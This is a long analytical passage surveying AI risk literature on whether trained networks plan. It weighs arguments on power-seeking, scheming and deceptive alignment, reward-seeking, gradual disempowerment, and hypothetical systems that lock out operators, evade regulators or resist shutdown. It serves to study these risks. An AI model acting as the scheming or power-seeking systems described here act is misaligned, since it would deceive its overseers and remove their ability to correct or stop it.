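Ordering a cake a week in advance is a harder case. Byrnes describes it as the brain using its model of the world to plan. The alternative explanation is that the person has learned to connect wanting food with ordering it ahead. Part of the argument for this explanation is that the reward arrives a week after the action, which makes the connection hard to learn from experience. If people solve this problem by copying each other, there may be no simple, general planning algorithm for a trained network to discover. An AI system would then learn planning as a set of particular behaviours, which its developers might find easier to see and correct than a planner hidden in its weights.

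The evidence for this view is mostly introspection. The view also leaves unexplained how the first person came to order ahead, and how people combine what they have learned in ways they have never seen anyone else do, for instance when a cancelled flight forces them to rearrange a trip around a wedding and a broken-down car. Carlsmith has an answer that applies even if the view is correct. He argues that all complex thinking consists of many simple steps, so behaviour built from habits and rules of thumb may or may not resemble planning a trip. A founder with the right habits still ends up with a company, and an AI system that had learned the habits of ambitious people might well end up with power, although it would be less likely than a general planner to invent a new way of getting it.

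### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts AI systems that plan but objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. People want particular jobs done, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no single job requires every ability. He expects different systems to do these jobs and other systems to automate the research that produces new systems. He calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services and thinks it could do everything that one general agent could. Some of the services would be agents, but he sees no compelling practical reason to build a general agent that improves itself.

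Drexler thinks that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less freedom it will have to do unexpected things, which is the opposite of what one might expect. He reasons that effort spent on anything outside the task is wasted, so strong optimisation tends to remove it, leaving well-optimised components no spare capacity for plans such as taking over the world.

This probably conflicts less than it seems to with Yudkowsky's view that optimising almost anything hard enough tends to produce reasoning about consequences, because the two of them have different tasks in mind. A component that checks circuit diagrams does better without thoughts about anything else. It is much harder to say which thoughts are irrelevant for a system that has to keep a company profitable for a year, because the behaviour of regulators, rivals and its own managers affects the result.

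Drexler would divide the company's work into separate tasks, as he does with medical research. Soares had worried that a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler answers that cancer research consists of many tasks, including developing laboratory techniques, modelling cells, comparing proposals, allocating money and running clinical trials, and that doctors, patients and regulators oversee parts of it. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all this as one job for a generic system to learn.

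He also doubts that competition will force people to hand over strategic decisions. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, a human in the loop may be too slow, but in strategy people have time to think and strong reasons to keep control. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one on instinct.

The best reply is Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, in which four systems plan together even though none of them plans alone, so checking each service separately isn't enough. Carlsmith also lists practical advantages of general systems. A factory with general-purpose robots doesn't have to replace them when it changes its product, and one assistant for email, scheduling and travel is easier to deal with than three that have to coordinate. People carry a phone even though its camera and torch are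 worse than the best separate ones. A specialised planner can also be dangerous, since a system that was good only at hacking could still copy itself onto computers all over the world.

Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it. But he claims that people could have most of the benefits of AI without general agents.

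Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Four years after the report, he accepted that this weakened part of his argument and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, though he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer them. The services model now seems to describe how people use AI better than how developers build it.

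Garfinkel's expectations fall somewhere in between. In a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he described a world in which individual systems gradually become more general, more independent and able to act over longer periods, alongside many other capable systems. If such systems had a basic problem in how they behaved, he would expect people to see smaller failures before the really dangerous ones.

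### Goals that last only as long as the task

A general system might still be safe if it had no lasting goals. A language model can work persistently on a user's program in one conversation and on someone else's holiday plans in the next, without any goal that connects the two. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical post, argues that two well-known stories of how AI could seize power leave out this possibility.

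The post accepts that AI systems will have goals in a modest sense, which it illustrates with a rat trained to walk three steps and press a lever. If an experimenter moves the rat back and it walks six steps to the lever, it makes sense to say that the rat is trying to reach the lever. The post predicts that AI systems will be like this, since developers train them to finish tasks despite obstacles. Their goals may even extend well past the end of the conversation. For example, a system that has to get someone to a meeting next Thursday might schedule it at a sensible hour and set reminders.

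What the post doubts is something it calls consequentialist planning. A system that plans in this sense has preferences about what happens after a training episode ends (an episode is one run through a training task). The preferences stay the same from one episode to the next, and the system chooses its outputs because they satisfy those preferences best. This is a much stronger condition than simulation-guided choice. The difference is easy to miss, because it depends on the order of two phrases. Write $e$ for an episode and $o$ for an outcome:

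$$\forall e\;\exists o:\ \text{the system pursues } o \text{ in } e$$

$$\exists o\;\forall e:\ \text{the system pursues } o \text{ in } e$$

The upper line means that the system pursues some outcome in every episode, perhaps a different one each time, while the lower line means that it pursues the same outcome in all of them. According to the post, the usual arguments support the upper line, but the takeover stories depend on the lower one.

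One of these stories is deceptive alignment, in which a system learns to behave well in training because this will let it pursue a different goal later. The post takes the story mainly from Evan Hubinger, who supports it partly by counting possible goals. He argues that almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to behave well until deployment, while only a very specific goal matches what people want, so training is more likely to find one of the many deceptive systems. The post replies with a parody by Quintin Pope. An image generator could secretly draw any of countless llamas in its early layers, then erase it before producing the requested picture. Nobody concludes that image generators do this, because there was no reason to expect llamas. Counting possible long-term goals is equally pointless unless there is already a reason to expect a long-term goal.

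Garfinkel had made a similar point to Lempel and colleagues. Most of the possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one combination has them all closed, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut. Predicting a technology therefore requires looking at what the process that produces it favours. According to the post on deceptive alignment, training would, if anything, work against a lasting private goal, because such a goal would compete with doing well on the task at hand.

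The other story, by Ajeya Cotra, starts from the predictable biases of human raters, which mean that a system can sometimes score higher by deceiving them than by doing what they intended. The system learns to value reward for its own sake, and after deployment it takes over in order to control its reward. The post objects that reward is a quantity used to adjust the weights during training and has no obvious meaning afterwards. People who lose their religion, by comparison, don't usually devote themselves to what God would have wanted if he had existed. To still want reward after training, a system would have to extend the idea to something like a number stored in a particular data centre, and doing so would gain it nothing in training. A system that cared only about reward in the current episode would do just as well in training. After deployment, it might flatter raters where ratings exist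 and otherwise fall back on old habits.

According to the post, the independent arguments for consequentialist planning are also weak. Planning is useful, but a useful system can take its goals from its instructions. On the post's reading, Yudkowsky argues that a system which reliably produces good outputs must select them by some fixed criterion. That may be so, but the criterion could be "do what the user asked, within these limits", which doesn't name any particular state of the world. A system with a temporary goal also wouldn't necessarily make that goal permanent. It would have some reason to protect the goal, just as a person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank. Most people don't rob the bank, because they also care about other things.

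One commenter objected most strongly to the limits in that criterion. If training makes a system avoid harm in every context, then avoiding harm looks very much like a lasting preference about outcomes. The post's author answered that harmlessness could filter the options the system considers without being an outcome it pursues. The commenter wasn't sure that this made an important difference, and it is hard to see one. Whether the system rejects harmful plans or never generates them, a concern about the future shapes what it does in every context. But people want the system to have this preference, so the objection weakens the post's definition more than its reassuring conclusion.

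Another commenter argued that temporary goals could be enough for a takeover. Suppose a typo in its instructions gives one copy of a system the sole goal of making paperclips. It could hack into other computers, give the same instructions to more copies of itself, and eventually write a new program with that goal permanently built in. The story is far-fetched, but the general point is good, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system have a problematic objective in a circumstance where power would help, even if its objective differs in other circumstances.

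Carlsmith agrees that short-term objectives would make power-seeking less attractive, because they leave less time to gain and use power. But he doubts that people will settle for AI systems with such objectives, since they will want AI to run factories, manage experiments and win political campaigns. He also expects reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps to produce longer-term objectives by default. If he is right, the post's reassurance applies best to AI that answers one request at a time.

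### Predictors that imitate people

An AI system that only imitates people seems safer still. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training favours accurate imitation.

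Carlsmith and Yudkowsky, by contrast, think that an AI system that predicts people well could contain an ability to plan. They worry that the system would then use this ability to pursue goals of its own, and that its plans would include controlling people because doing so would help achieve those goals.

Cohen and Hutter don't deny that the predictor would have this ability. They argue that it needs only the human version, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, rather than one that uses every available resource to make sure of success. They also point out that a planning routine has to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what the actions do. If the routine works out which emails and bank transfers would get some computers manufactured, its output is only a description of those emails and transfers. The computers get made only if something else sends the emails and moves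 the money, and imitating people doesn't require the predictor to contain a part that carries out the routine's plans.

In an older argument, Yudkowsky describes how the prediction task itself could give a planning routine inside the network a goal. Predicting people well may require decisions about where to direct attention. The part of the network that makes those decisions would aim for accurate predictions, and control over the world's resources might help it achieve them. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in this part's experience, its choices have only affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest model that fits that experience covers only the calculation and stops when the prediction is finished. A good predictor must know a great deal about the Earth, but it can have that knowledge without a model in which its own choices change the Earth. In Carlsmith's terms, this part of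 the network would plan without strategic awareness.

They also consider a deceptive planner inside the imitator that lets good imitations through during training and waits for deployment. Until then, it only has to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They argue that this requires no planning, so training would tend to replace the planner with something very simple or put its weights to better use. They don't consider the argument conclusive, partly because it depends on how future networks are built.

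The argument from history is strong for an imitator that acts like one person at human speed. It is less convincing for a million copies working together around the clock, because no human group has ever worked that way for them to imitate. Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to imitation. They think that agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term pose a serious risk of extinction, and that governments should restrict them. Developers now use reinforcement learning on most leading language models, so the argument covers less of current AI than the paper's title might suggest.

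None of these sceptics denies planning altogether. Garfinkel comes closest, but only for shallow feedforward networks, and the track record suggests only that some tasks don't require planning. Those who see human planning as a set of social habits reject a general planning algorithm but accept that people show planning behaviour. Drexler, *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, and Cohen and Hutter all accept that systems may plan, but deny that the planning must serve a broad or lasting goal of the system's own. An experiment showing that a network chooses actions by simulating their outcomes would therefore not refute most of their case.

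## The case that catastrophe does not require AI planning

AI could cause a catastrophe even if trained networks never choose actions by simulating outcomes. A system might take power because training made it good at getting results in many situations, or because it was rewarded in training for controlling things. People could also do the planning themselves, or hand so much work over to AI that they lost control without any system trying to take it.

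### Getting results in new circumstances

Carlsmith regards the step from planning to power-seeking as one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. In a footnote, he therefore sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning, and he thanks the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for discussing it with him. It makes three assumptions:

- a system's behaviour promotes a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances;
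- this behaviour should generalise to some new circumstance;
- in that circumstance, seeking power would promote the outcome.

If all three hold, we should expect the system to seek power there, however it picks its actions. For example, a system trained to keep factories running might learn, from dealing with broken machines, late deliveries and power cuts, to get around whatever stops production. If a regulator orders one of the factories to close after deployment, the system might treat the order as one more interruption and move production somewhere the regulator can't reach, without having modelled what regulators do.

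The argument mostly depends on the assumption that the behaviour will generalise. Carlsmith finds this plausible for a system that developers have optimised across enough different circumstances. But developers wouldn't reward results alone. If they also penalised any power-seeking they saw, training would have selected for getting results without it, and that behaviour might generalise instead. The factory system, for example, might have received hundreds of stop orders in training and earned reward only when it obeyed them. Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker after this kind of training.

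The same penalties might work on a planner, but Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult, because a planner whose model covers power would have to keep overlooking power even though it would help. He calls this "a delicate dance". A system without such a model doesn't have this problem.

If power-seeking comes from generalisation, it should mostly appear in situations that resemble ones where something similar worked in training, whereas a planner could find a way of getting power that had never come up before. But if generalisation alone could produce power-seeking, showing that a system doesn't plan would be no reassurance. Carlsmith leaves open whether the ability to get results in such a wide range of situations would itself require planning, in which case the footnote wouldn't describe a separate danger.

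### Habits of taking control

Training can also reward a system for controlling resources, as it did in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps but locked them away because the seekers could use them. In another version of the game, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

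The agents may have done little or no planning, even though locking the ramps looks like strategy. Hiders that happened to lock a ramp would have earned more reward, and training would have made them more likely to do it again. Carlsmith points out that the experimenters weren't trying to discourage any of this. They seem to have been testing whether agents would learn to use tools. The experiment is decent evidence that a system can learn through reward to take control of things, but it can't show whether the habit would survive training against it.

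A trained system can keep a habit after the habit stops being useful. Carlsmith mentions that a system might come to value power for its own sake because power went along with good performance in training. Some simple systems have come to pursue other resources in a similar way. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Carlsmith reports a simulation in which evolving agents could hide from predators in trees. They became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

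The planning argument wouldn't lead us to expect a system to keep acquiring things it no longer needs. A planner that collects keys to open chests has no reason to collect more once it has enough, and one that seeks power as a means to a goal should stop when more power no longer helps. But a system that acquires things out of habit may continue past that point.

Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of the risk argument, doubts that such errors will become catastrophic. He expects them to become rarer as systems train on more varied data, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence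 about what a system would do because, as Carlsmith had argued, understanding what people want is different from pursuing it.

Thorstad is probably right about the scale, though. A habit must come from behaviour that training rewarded, and no system can practise taking over a country thousands of times. Habits could make a system grab computing power or money in ways it had practised. A takeover would require combining those habits into something new, and planning would be most useful for that.

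### Counting the goals that favour power

A more abstract argument doesn't depend on what training rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about decision procedures that people can direct toward many different goals, whether or not the procedures plan.

The video game Pac-Man provides an example. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. A procedure takes in a value for each ending and picks the ending with the highest value. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways.

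| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six cases, simply because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die.

To generalise this, let $\theta$ be the setting that points the procedure at a goal, such as one row of the table. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from the set $A$ (here, the ghost), and $p(B\mid\theta)$ the probability that it picks one from $B$ (the fruit). The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every setting that favours $A$ can be rearranged in $n$ ways so that it favours $B$, without any two of these rearrangements producing the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of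 any starting setting,

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : p(A\mid\theta') > p(B\mid\theta')\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". The proof is short. Each setting that favours $A$ comes with $n$ settings of its own that favour $B$, so there must be at least $n$ times as many of the latter. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's.

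Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could do well on a wide range of goals. Staying alive in Pac-Man fits this definition because a living Pac-Man has more options than a dead one.

The procedure doesn't need to plan, or even to choose the best outcome. One of the paper's example procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks one of the three endings at random. Both are retargetable, while a procedure that always picks the ghost isn't.

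Even so, a procedure that picks an ending at random must be able to bring that ending about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so if a procedure can reach any of them, it will leave the room under most goals. But DQN, an early reinforcement learning system, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the rewards they consider, so nobody can retarget it to do so. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better and is probably far more retargetable.

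Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that above some level of ability most reward settings will therefore produce agents that seek power in the real world. On this view, which differs from Carlsmith's, power-seeking should become more common as developers get better at training systems to achieve whatever they reward, even if the systems don't internally simulate outcomes. The proof doesn't assume planning, but a system may need to plan to reach distant outcomes in the real world. So the theorem doesn't show that systems that don't plan can become capable enough for power-seeking to make them dangerous.

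### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2024) says in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this speculation goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs its own argument. His more detailed objections concern a 2021 theorem by Turner and others about optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's later result extends that theorem, and Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to it too.

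He first says that the risk argument requires many agents to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. It isn't enough that power would help with many goals, or that many agents would pursue some of it. Most people want to be paid, but very few want to rule the world. The theorems are about keeping options open, for instance by not being shut down, and an agent that wants to save whales also has reason to do that. This objection succeeds, and Turner and Tadepalli concede much of it. They say they haven't proved that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, and they mention that people would want a robotic cartographer to protect itself from being deactivated.

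Thorstad also questions whether counting states is informative at all. Suppose designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Agents might really go, which would give designers an easy way to make them safe. But a sophisticated agent might see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, and then the number of states would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

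Part of the analysis of Montezuma's Revenge suggests an answer. The reward there depends on which items the agent has collected, such as keys and swords, and not on the particular screen. A thousand dream states without a key or a sword would all be worth the same, so adding them wouldn't make an agent more likely to seek them. But the result then depends on which features of the world a system learns to value in training, which we can't determine by counting states.

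Thorstad's remaining objection, which is his strongest, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows was similar. We can learn little about a process from the number of bad possibilities if it doesn't choose between them at random.

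When developers get a reward wrong, they usually still reward something close to what they want, such as work that looks good to a human rater, and they penalise power-seeking when they notice it. Turner and Tadepalli could reply that their result applies to training procedures, but it counts shuffled rewards, which these mistakes don't resemble. The count is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing about how a system was trained, but it should carry little weight once they know more. Turner later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because he had wrongly thought of reinforcement learning as producing systems that maximise reward.

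### Planning by people

After this change of mind, Turner wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that there is no good evidence that language models will become an existential risk by themselves if nobody gives them a large-scale task. He still worries about what people will do with AI, including misuse by states, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and the concentration of power in opaque automated systems and their owners.

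People who misuse an AI system could do the planning themselves. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but doesn't plan. Officials decide which governments to infiltrate, when to act and when to stay hidden, and the system carries out each step. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a much narrower weapon of this kind, and its aims and strategy came from the people behind it. With a more general system, a small group might gain permanent control over everyone else, which would disempower most of humanity just as much as a takeover by an AI system would.

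This scenario still involves planning, but people do it, so the argument requires AI systems to have only the first of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability. The danger could therefore arrive before AI systems can plan strategically. The warning signs would also be different. Investigators could look for orders, payments and messages between people, whereas an AI planner's intentions might be visible only in its activations. Officials can direct only so many operations at once, which limits the scale.

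How much earlier the danger would arrive depends on how long systems can be superhuman at hacking or persuasion without planning. If those abilities require planning, the danger may not arrive any earlier, although misuse would be just as dangerous.

### Losing control gradually

Catastrophe might also happen without any human or machine trying to take control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking".

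They begin by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and consumer choice, but at least as much because these systems need people to function. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights.

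If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence on people disappears. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Wages fall, so people have less to spend, and the economy responds less to what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

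On this account, a catastrophe could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. There might also be no identifiable moment when AI took over. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of control that no single agent or event causes. It suggests that managing the risk would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

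The AI systems in this scenario may well plan. A system that replaces managers and civil servants probably has to, at least in the sense of choosing actions by simulating their outcomes. If AI turned out to be bad at planning, people would keep some valuable jobs and some of their leverage. But the planning doesn't have to serve a goal that conflicts with what the system's owner wants.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect to happen as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it, and fear of AI could likewise produce protest movements, new laws or serious conflict long before AI could replace everyone.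 He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must choose to walk through.

This is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, but Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people's means of resistance would weaken as the process went on. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would succeed.

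### Harm that doesn't fight back

The obvious reply to all these arguments is that harm is easier to contain when its source isn't resisting. Carlsmith makes a similar point by contrasting a planner with a nuclear accident. A planner could predict how people will try to correct it and act first.

The reply works well for a single system with bad habits. Operators can switch it off, retrain it or change its surroundings in a way it hasn't met. The hiders learned to counter the seekers' tricks through more training, which a deployed system with fixed weights wouldn't get. The reply is less convincing if training has produced habits that happen to obstruct correction. The factory system, for example, might treat a technician who has come to turn it off as another interruption. Resistance can also arise by selection, without planning. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the ones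 that survive treatment multiply. If AI systems were copying themselves across many computers, the copies that were hardest to remove would be the ones left.

The reply doesn't apply when people do the planning, because officials who are using AI to seize power will hide what they are doing and fight anyone who tries to stop them. But they are a familiar kind of opponent, and governments already have police, spies, treaties and controls on access to dangerous technology, although these have a mixed record.

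Gradual disempowerment falls in between. The AI systems might accept every correction, but the companies and governments that profit from them might refuse to make any. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that economic growth could look excellent by the usual measures while people lost influence. Voters might then see little reason to intervene until their votes and work no longer mattered much.

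## Which risk arguments need which kind of planning

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel agreed with Carlsmith that planning is very important but thought they disagreed about "exactly why" it matters for AI risk. Part of the difficulty is that the various risk arguments don't all depend on the same kind of planning.

### Noticing that power would help

In his discussion with Garfinkel, Carlsmith said he cares about simulation-guided choice mainly because instrumental convergence makes the most sense for systems that choose this way. A system might also come to seek power through learned habits, without planning. But he pictures power-seeking AI systems modeling the world to achieve their goals and noticing that power would help.

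He thinks this can happen without lasting improvement. Suppose a developer has trained several planners that didn't seek power, and now trains another that can run more sophisticated simulations. On some inputs, the new planner finds that power would help, so it tries to get some or starts deceiving people. In the electrical grid example, the new planner might be the first whose model includes the operators, and so the first that can predict what locking them out would achieve.

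The new planner also doesn't need to be able to think for longer. A fixed number of steps is enough if they cover the relevant actions and their results, and the system doesn't need to remember the calculation afterwards. Keeping the weights fixed after deployment therefore doesn't protect against this kind of power-seeking. The older planners' good record isn't very reassuring if they behaved well only because they couldn't find the power-seeking option.

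Testing the new planner helps only if the tests include the right circumstances. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input from one that merely doesn't do so on the inputs it receives. A fixed policy already determines a response to every input, including those nobody has tested.

The planner needs strategic awareness. Garfinkel suggested defining the dangerous systems as those that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give them great and lasting power over their users. This definition emphasizes what a system can predict, which seems right for this argument, because a planner whose model of the world leaves people out is no closer to seizing power if it has ten times as long to think.

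### Turning up the search

Kokotajlo asked Garfinkel why it should matter whether a system can easily improve its performance without learning. One possible reason is a worry that Yudkowsky raised in a 2021 written conversation with AI researcher Richard Ngo about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have artificial general intelligence for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world "if its intelligence dial is turned up".

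He didn't say there what the dial controls. Turning it up might partly mean training bigger systems, which doesn't depend on any particular kind of planning. But Carlsmith also connects the worry to running the same program with larger limits on its loops, as when a search program looks further ahead. This version depends on the thinking-time criterion, because a longer search helps only if more computing time improves the decision.

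KataGo plays much better with search, so testing its network only without search would badly underestimate it. If a system with knowledge of the wider world worked the same way, anyone with a copy and enough hardware could make it more capable by changing one setting, the amount of search. Regulators would have no new training run to notice, and the developer might have tested the system's safety only with less search.

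Carlsmith agreed that a system is quite a bit more worrying if someone can adjust its planning in this way, and said this worry is fairly independent of whether planning leaves a lasting improvement. A system might forget all its simulations and still have a search depth that anyone can change. Another might learn from its own planning, but have the relevant settings inside an opaque network where neither its developers nor the system can adjust them. For this worry to apply, a system must meet the thinking-time criterion and someone must be able to change the setting. People meet the criterion because they make better decisions with more time, but nobody can give a person a thousand years to think about a move.

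### Planning that changes the planner

Carlsmith thinks planning with lasting effects brings a danger of its own. It lets a system change its policy without new data, which he expects to make surprising behaviour more likely.

Suppose a company tests a system on Friday, cuts it off from all new information, and leaves it running simulations over the weekend. If the system only makes simulation-guided choices, it will respond to the same situations on Monday the way it did on Friday. If it also meets the lasting-improvement criterion, it may have found new strategies over the weekend, so Friday's tests may no longer describe its behavior. The company couldn't detect this change from a record of the system's weekend inputs, because the record would be empty.

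New abilities can also make an old incentive matter for the first time. Carlsmith points out that someone who learns how to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so. The same applies to any system that keeps learning, including from new data, and he treats lasting improvement as part of that wider risk. A system with fixed weights would be easier to control, but he doubts that developers will always keep the weights fixed, because people may want systems that remember earlier events and learn on the job.

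Fixing a system's weights may not stop its planning from having lasting effects, because the system may be able to read notes it wrote earlier. Whether it then meets the criterion depends on whether the notes count as part of the system, the same ambiguity that Carlsmith and Garfinkel ran into with the word "policy". A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* proposed giving a system its task, some reference material and any necessary results from earlier steps, but no record of its earlier thinking, because that record might include goals it had made up for itself.

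### Behaving well in training to gain power later

Deceptive alignment requires a planner to look further ahead. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, either for itself or for other AI systems. He put the probability of this at about 25 percent for a goal-directed system somewhat better than human level that understands its own situation, if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time on varied, long tasks. He gives three conditions for scheming:

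- the system understands that it is in training, what training rewards, and roughly how the world works;
- it cares about what its actions lead to after the current episode;
- it believes that getting reward now will bring power later, and that this power will serve its goals.

Ordinary planning is insufficient because of the second condition. A system that wants only a high score on the current episode gains nothing from getting through training with its goal intact, because the episode will be over by then. It might still deceive its raters if that raises the score, or try to escape if that would bring the reward before the episode ends. But a schemer behaves well now for the sake of a later payoff, and a planner that ignores everything after the episode can't find that payoff.

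What developers call an episode doesn't necessarily show how far ahead a system has learned to plan. Carlsmith instead uses the word for the period over which training actually pushes the system to improve its results. Suppose developers reset a simulated office every evening and call each day an episode. If Monday's actions affect Tuesday's reward, and training responds to this, the system is under pressure to plan across both days. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which very simple agents, trained by a supposedly short-sighted method, learned to optimise across episodes.

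Scheming doesn't seem to require planning that meets either strict criterion. A schemer wouldn't have to remember its plan, because it could work out again in every episode that it should behave well. It also wouldn't need extra time if its usual number of steps was enough to reach that conclusion.

But Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could hurt the system's performance, so that training would work against the reasoning. The system has to work backwards from a distant goal to the value of doing well today, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop doing well. He suggests that developers could make the reasoning hurt performance more by putting systems under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real chances to escape hard to distinguish from traps.

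The task may also require much less planning than scheming does. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith imagines an assistant trained to answer short requests helpfully and honestly. It might earn much of its reward through good habits that don't depend on any calculation about the future. A schemer, however, has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and it has to be ready to stop when it calculates otherwise. AlphaStar adapts well enough to win at StarCraft, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term strategy for power. So even if a task clearly involves planning, success at it is weak evidence that a system could scheme.

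Carlsmith and *Two Tales of AI Takeover* disagree about how easily a system would acquire a goal that outlasts the episode. Carlsmith finds it plausible that goals have no time limit by default, since a system that learns to value something may value it whenever it happens. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that many goals have an end built in, such as baking bread or winning a chess match. It grants that people usually pursue these goals for the sake of something else, but argues that this doesn't clearly make them harder for a system to learn. This reply is fairly convincing for systems trained on short jobs, but less so for a system trained to make as much money as possible for a company over the next year. Carlsmith expects goals that outlast the episode to be more likely in systems like that.

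### Why a planner can be harmless

MuZero shows that planning alone doesn't make a system dangerous. It plans its moves in chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, but it is harmless because its model, like AlphaGo's, covers only the game. With much more search, MuZero might find better moves, but its model still wouldn't include the person who can switch it off.

The breadth of the world model is therefore at least as important as the kind of planning, and it may be hard to limit. In the review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel gives the example of an autonomous weapon, which has to predict the effects of its actions in some detail. It may be difficult to build one that can do this but can't predict that killing its overseer would keep the overseer from shutting it down.

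A planner's time horizon matters even for power-seeking that involves no deception in training. A system with a short-term objective has less time to gain and use power, and is more likely to give it up once it has finished, as Carlsmith points out. But no time horizon is safe for every system, since a more capable one can do more in the same time. A short-term goal can also have long-term effects. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives a far-fetched example in which a system that cares only about the current episode spends the first half of it building a second system. The second system takes over the universe, then spends a trillion years working out the best possible ending to the first one's episode.

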